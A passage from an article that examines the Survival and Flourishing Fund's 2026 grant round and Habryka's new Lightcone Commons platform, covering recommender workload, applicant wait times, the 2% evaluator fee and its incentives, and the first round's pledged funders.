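| The software regularly deleted his changes | The edit log showed that one of his notes had reverted to an earlier version and that three had lost text. He could restore them |
| AI-generated names for the proposals were confusing | Staff chose the names by hand |
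| Recommenders had poor ways to divide the work | They could mark their interest in the app and claim proposals to investigate |
| SFF apparently didn't interview its users | It does, though more interviews would be valuable |
| Decisions take five months | Speculation Grants exist to get money out faster, and Speculators approved over $8 million in April and May |
| The application is exceptionally long | A shorter one would attract more low-effort submissions |

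SFC is better placed than Zach to know how its staff named the proposals or how many of them a bug affected. Its log shows that notes were lost, but apparently less often than he thought. SFC's answer on workload is weaker. It says the required work was the same as in 2025 apart from the extra skimming, but 30 hours may have been too low an estimate then as well. Mowshowitz says he has consistently spent more than that, sometimes several times more.

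In 2026 he still felt very short of time, even though he already knew the process and many of the applicants. He blamed much of this on procedures that made him return to every application several times, often in short sessions, without learning much. He considered Zach's specific criticisms valid. But he found the new AI tools very helpful, saw big gains from improvements made during the round, and remained positive about SFF overall.

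Zach predicted that at least three of the other five Main Track recommenders would call the experience negative overall, but expected most of them to be less pessimistic than he was. People who enjoyed the round have less reason to write about it, so the few public accounts are a poor guide to what the typical recommender thought. SFC planned to collect feedback and interview recommenders as the round ended. Publishing the answers would help anyone considering the next round.

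### What the wait costs applicants

The main round happens once a year, so many applicants wait much longer than the five months from deadline to decision. A group that discovers at a random point in the year that it needs money will wait 5 to 17 months for a decision, 11 on average, and its plans may well have changed by then.

Speculation Grants shorten the wait, but usually for only part of the money. If nearly all of the 200 or so proposals had one, the $8 million that Speculators approved that spring averages roughly $40,000 each. That could support one researcher for a few months, but a new organization would need one of the few much larger grants to hire a team.

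The length of the form is harder to judge. Zach thinks it wastes applicants' time and deters some promising projects. A commenter used to US National Institutes of Health applications, which can exceed 100 pages, found SFF's much easier but still complained of near-duplicate questions.

SFC is probably right that a shorter form would bring in more careless applications, but a long form is an inefficient way to keep them out. Suppose the extra questions take each of 200 serious applicants ten hours and deter 300 careless ones, whom a Speculator could reject in five minutes each. The serious applicants would work 2,000 extra hours to save that Speculator 25 hours. Even if all 40 Speculators would otherwise have looked at all 300 careless applications, the longer form would save them only 1,000 hours in total. AI writing tools have probably also made length a weaker deterrent, since a careless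 applicant can now fill in twenty boxes almost as quickly as four.

### Faults that better software wouldn't fix

Zach attributes most of SFF's problems to bad execution. SFF could fix the bugs, the long form, the poor training and the missing information about applicants' finances without changing how it turns curves into grants. These problems are therefore separate from the subject of his companion post, *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, which is what an ordinary foundation can do better than the S-Process.

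Rotating the recommenders causes some of the other problems. At a foundation, one person can follow an organization for years, advise it and explain what the donor thinks of it. Zach says SFF has no institutional knowledge, though a reply to his post called this an overstatement. Three to six of the six to twelve recommenders typically return, and SFC's paid staff and most of the Speculators also stay on, which preserves some knowledge of the applicants. But unless SFF assigns someone to check, it can easily miss that a group didn't do what it promised last year.

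Rotation also makes it hard to steer grantees. A foundation can offer a group $500,000 on condition that it hires a research manager or drops a risky project. An S-Process recommender can tell the group what she would like, but the group doesn't know how much money she will direct this year or whether she will be back next year. She could in theory restrict her grant to a particular purpose, though Zach thinks this is tricky to arrange.

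Because several independent recommenders all need to see an application, sensitive information reaches more people than it would at a foundation where one grantmaker handles it. This would be true even if the same recommenders served every year. Zach says SFF can't fund things privately at all.

Another participant added that a foundation can decide it wants a certain project to exist and then look for people to do it. Someone who serves for three months and then returns to another job can't make that kind of commitment. One commenter who searches for projects this way in reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology in human reproduction, said each grant takes days and often weeks or months of work. Much of that work may be wasted without a budget promised in advance. SFF has handled this kind of grantmaking outside the S-Process, through its Initiative Committee, and Speculators can do a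 little of it with smaller sums.

Habryka's main defense of independent evaluators is that they criticize one another. Foundation staff share a reputation, he argues, so they hide disagreements from the donor and cover for each other's mistakes. Zach worried that recommenders who compete for money will tell funders what they want to hear, perhaps even more than foundation staff do. Both could easily be right, because a recommender can expose a rival's bad grant and also flatter the funder.

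### From Lightspeed to Lightcone Commons

Habryka had tried to build a faster grant process before. In 2023 Lightcone ran Lightspeed Grants with about five evaluators. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, Lightcone told applicants that the form should take one to two hours and that it aimed to respond within two weeks. It received about 600 requests, and the round ended with $9.62 million in recommended grants.

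In July 2026 Habryka announced *Lightcone Commons*, which keeps the independent evaluators and changes much of what surrounds them.

| | SFF's 2026 Main Round | Lightcone Commons, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Once a year | Every three months |
| Time from deadline to decision | About five months | Two months |
| Application | Long form | Four required sections |
| Speculation Grant | Normally needed | Not needed |
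| Reading | Skim every proposal and form opinions on 50 | Evaluators choose what to read |
| Meetings | Required | Optional |
| Stated workload | 30 hours | At least 40–50 hours at the start, plus 20–30 each round |

The four sections cover what the applicant is working on, what it would do with the money, who is involved and logistical details. Applicants can edit their answers after submitting them. Habryka also imported recent applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so some people didn't have to write a new one. He accepts applications from companies and from individuals without a host charity. Applicants in Russia and India are exceptions in practice, because he has found it nearly impossible to send money there.

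On the announced schedule, a group that needs money at a random time would wait two to five months, averaging 3.5, compared with 11 at SFF. Habryka hopes to shorten the wait. He told a commenter that only the first round needed a fixed pool of applications, and that he might switch to monthly rounds in early 2027, with decisions in two or three weeks. Lightspeed also aimed for two weeks, so applicants probably shouldn't count on the faster decisions yet.

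Some projects could get money sooner from "direct grantors", who resemble Speculators. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round assigns to the project goes back into the grantor's budget. If the round assigns the project nothing, the grantor's budget loses the $10,000, although funders can choose to make up some of the loss.

Dropping the Speculation Grant requirement lets in groups that no Speculator knows, but someone still has to sort the applications. Lightcone's staff read each one first, give it one to five stars, tag it by subject and add a score from Pangram, a tool that estimates whether AI wrote the text. One commenter asked whether the staff would in effect become pre-evaluators. They probably will to some extent, because evaluators with hundreds of applications to read will be tempted to start with those that have the most stars. But evaluators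 can still read one-star applications, whereas most applications that fail to get a Speculation Grant never reach an SFF recommender.

Mowshowitz, who joined as an evaluator, plans to leave out anything far from the subjects he knows. This should make his work more manageable and his rankings better informed, but it could hurt unusual applicants. Habryka says SFF makes sure at least one recommender investigates every application in a round. If every evaluator on Lightcone Commons keeps to familiar subjects, a project outside all of those subjects may get no serious reading.

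Lightcone Commons also addresses the lack of memory between rounds. Evaluators can stay on from one round to the next and will be able to read what others previously wrote about an organization, if the writers agreed to share it. But applicants may have less privacy, because funders, evaluators and direct grantors can all see an application by default, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*.

Habryka didn't want special tracks or theme rounds, but he let funders invite applications on subjects they cared about. For example, the nonprofit Ought sponsors Lightcone Commons' entry page *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. Applications made through that page also enter the general round, unlike applications to SFF's theme rounds.

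The stated workload is larger than SFF's. An evaluator who takes part in four rounds should expect to spend at least 120 to 170 hours in her first year. Mowshowitz had planned to update his annual guide for donors in 2026, but he wrote in *Giving Tuesday* (2026) that he hadn't found the time. He didn't blame his work as an evaluator, but evaluating for any platform leaves him less time for other work, and he worked for both SFF and Lightcone Commons that year.

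### What a 2% fee rewards

Evaluators on Lightcone Commons receive 2% of the money they direct, and Lightcone charges another 3%. Both fees come on top of the grant, so giving away $1 million costs a funder $1.05 million. Large donors get discounts.

A funder with a $1 million portfolio pays $20,000 for the judgment of an evaluator who may know the field far better than she does. Habryka suggests that a funder who doesn't already trust any of the evaluators spend about 10 hours choosing among them, or about 50 hours if she wants to choose the organizations herself. Someone giving $100,000 would therefore pay a $2,000 fee to save about 40 hours, or $50 an hour. Someone giving $5 million would pay $100,000 at the full rate to save the same 40 hours, so she has a better reason to hire her own evaluator.

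Evaluators earn the fee by persuading funders, whether or not the grants turn out well. An evaluator who tells a funder to stop at $1 million because the remaining projects aren't worth funding earns $20,000 less than one who finds uses for $2 million. Competition doesn't correct this, because every evaluator, and Lightcone, gains when funders give more in total. Yet one of the main things a funder needs to learn from evaluators is when their recommendations stop being worth the money.

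The fee may favor large grants, though it doesn't favor one organization over another. An evaluator with $1 million to direct earns $20,000 whether they make two grants or fifty, but fifty take much more work. The platform's founder, however, says that many of the most effective grants are small.

Paying for influence also gives evaluators a stronger reason to criticize one another. If Alice persuades a funder that Bob's favorite project is hopeless, some of Bob's budget and the attached fee may move to her. Habryka wants evaluators to find each other's mistakes, but the payment also rewards unfair criticism if it persuades funders.

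Some of these problems would shrink if funders paid evaluators a fixed fee, agreed before anyone knew how much money each evaluator would direct. The fee would still attract people who can't afford to work 100 hours unpaid. It would give them less reason to talk up a weak round, though they would still want the influence and an invitation to the next one. Funders can already arrange something similar by bringing an evaluator who is on their own payroll, in which case they can waive the 2%.

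Lightcone could earn a substantial amount from its 3% fee, which comes to $600,000 on a $20 million round. Four such rounds a year would bring in $2.4 million before discounts and running costs, more than the roughly $2 million it expected to need from donors for 2026. One reader of Mowshowitz's post found it odd that an organization so often short of money should run a platform for giving money away. The fee might end that shortage, but Lightcone would then depend on funders continuing to give.

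Habryka is also an evaluator and chooses most of the others. Two of the first seven he named, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, are from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has often needed grants of this kind. His announcement doesn't describe anything like SFF's vote on conflicts of interest. Funders have to watch for conflicts themselves. They can see each evaluator's funding order by default, and they can withhold their money.

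### The first round's money

Habryka expected participants to give $15–25 million in the first round. In July his tentative list was:

| Funder | Amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if other funders gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million |
| An anonymous donor | At least $3 million |
| A second anonymous donor | At least $2 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2 million |
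| ARM Fund | About $2 million |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | About $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | About $100,000 |

These offers total about $24.3 million, 62% of it from Tallinn and Moskovitz. The new platform gave applicants another group of evaluators to persuade, but they still depended on the same two donors as in SFF's 2026 Main Round for most of the money.

Tallinn's condition also gave Moskovitz more influence than his $5 million alone would have. Without Moskovitz, the other offers came to about $9.3 million, just short of the $10 million that Tallinn required. If Tallinn had held to his condition and nobody else had given more, Moskovitz's withdrawal would have cut the round from $24.3 million to $9.3 million. Funders could withdraw until they locked in their grants. They then had two months to send the money, and Habryka said he would bar anyone who didn't from all later rounds.

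Moskovitz offered to raise his total to $10 million over the first year if the first round went well. Habryka planned to announce the round's recommendations around October 23. Lightcone Commons has since announced that the grants are decided and published a report on what they funded. The amounts in the table are July offers, made before the evaluators had done their work, so only that report can show how much each funder finally gave and whether Tallinn's condition was met.
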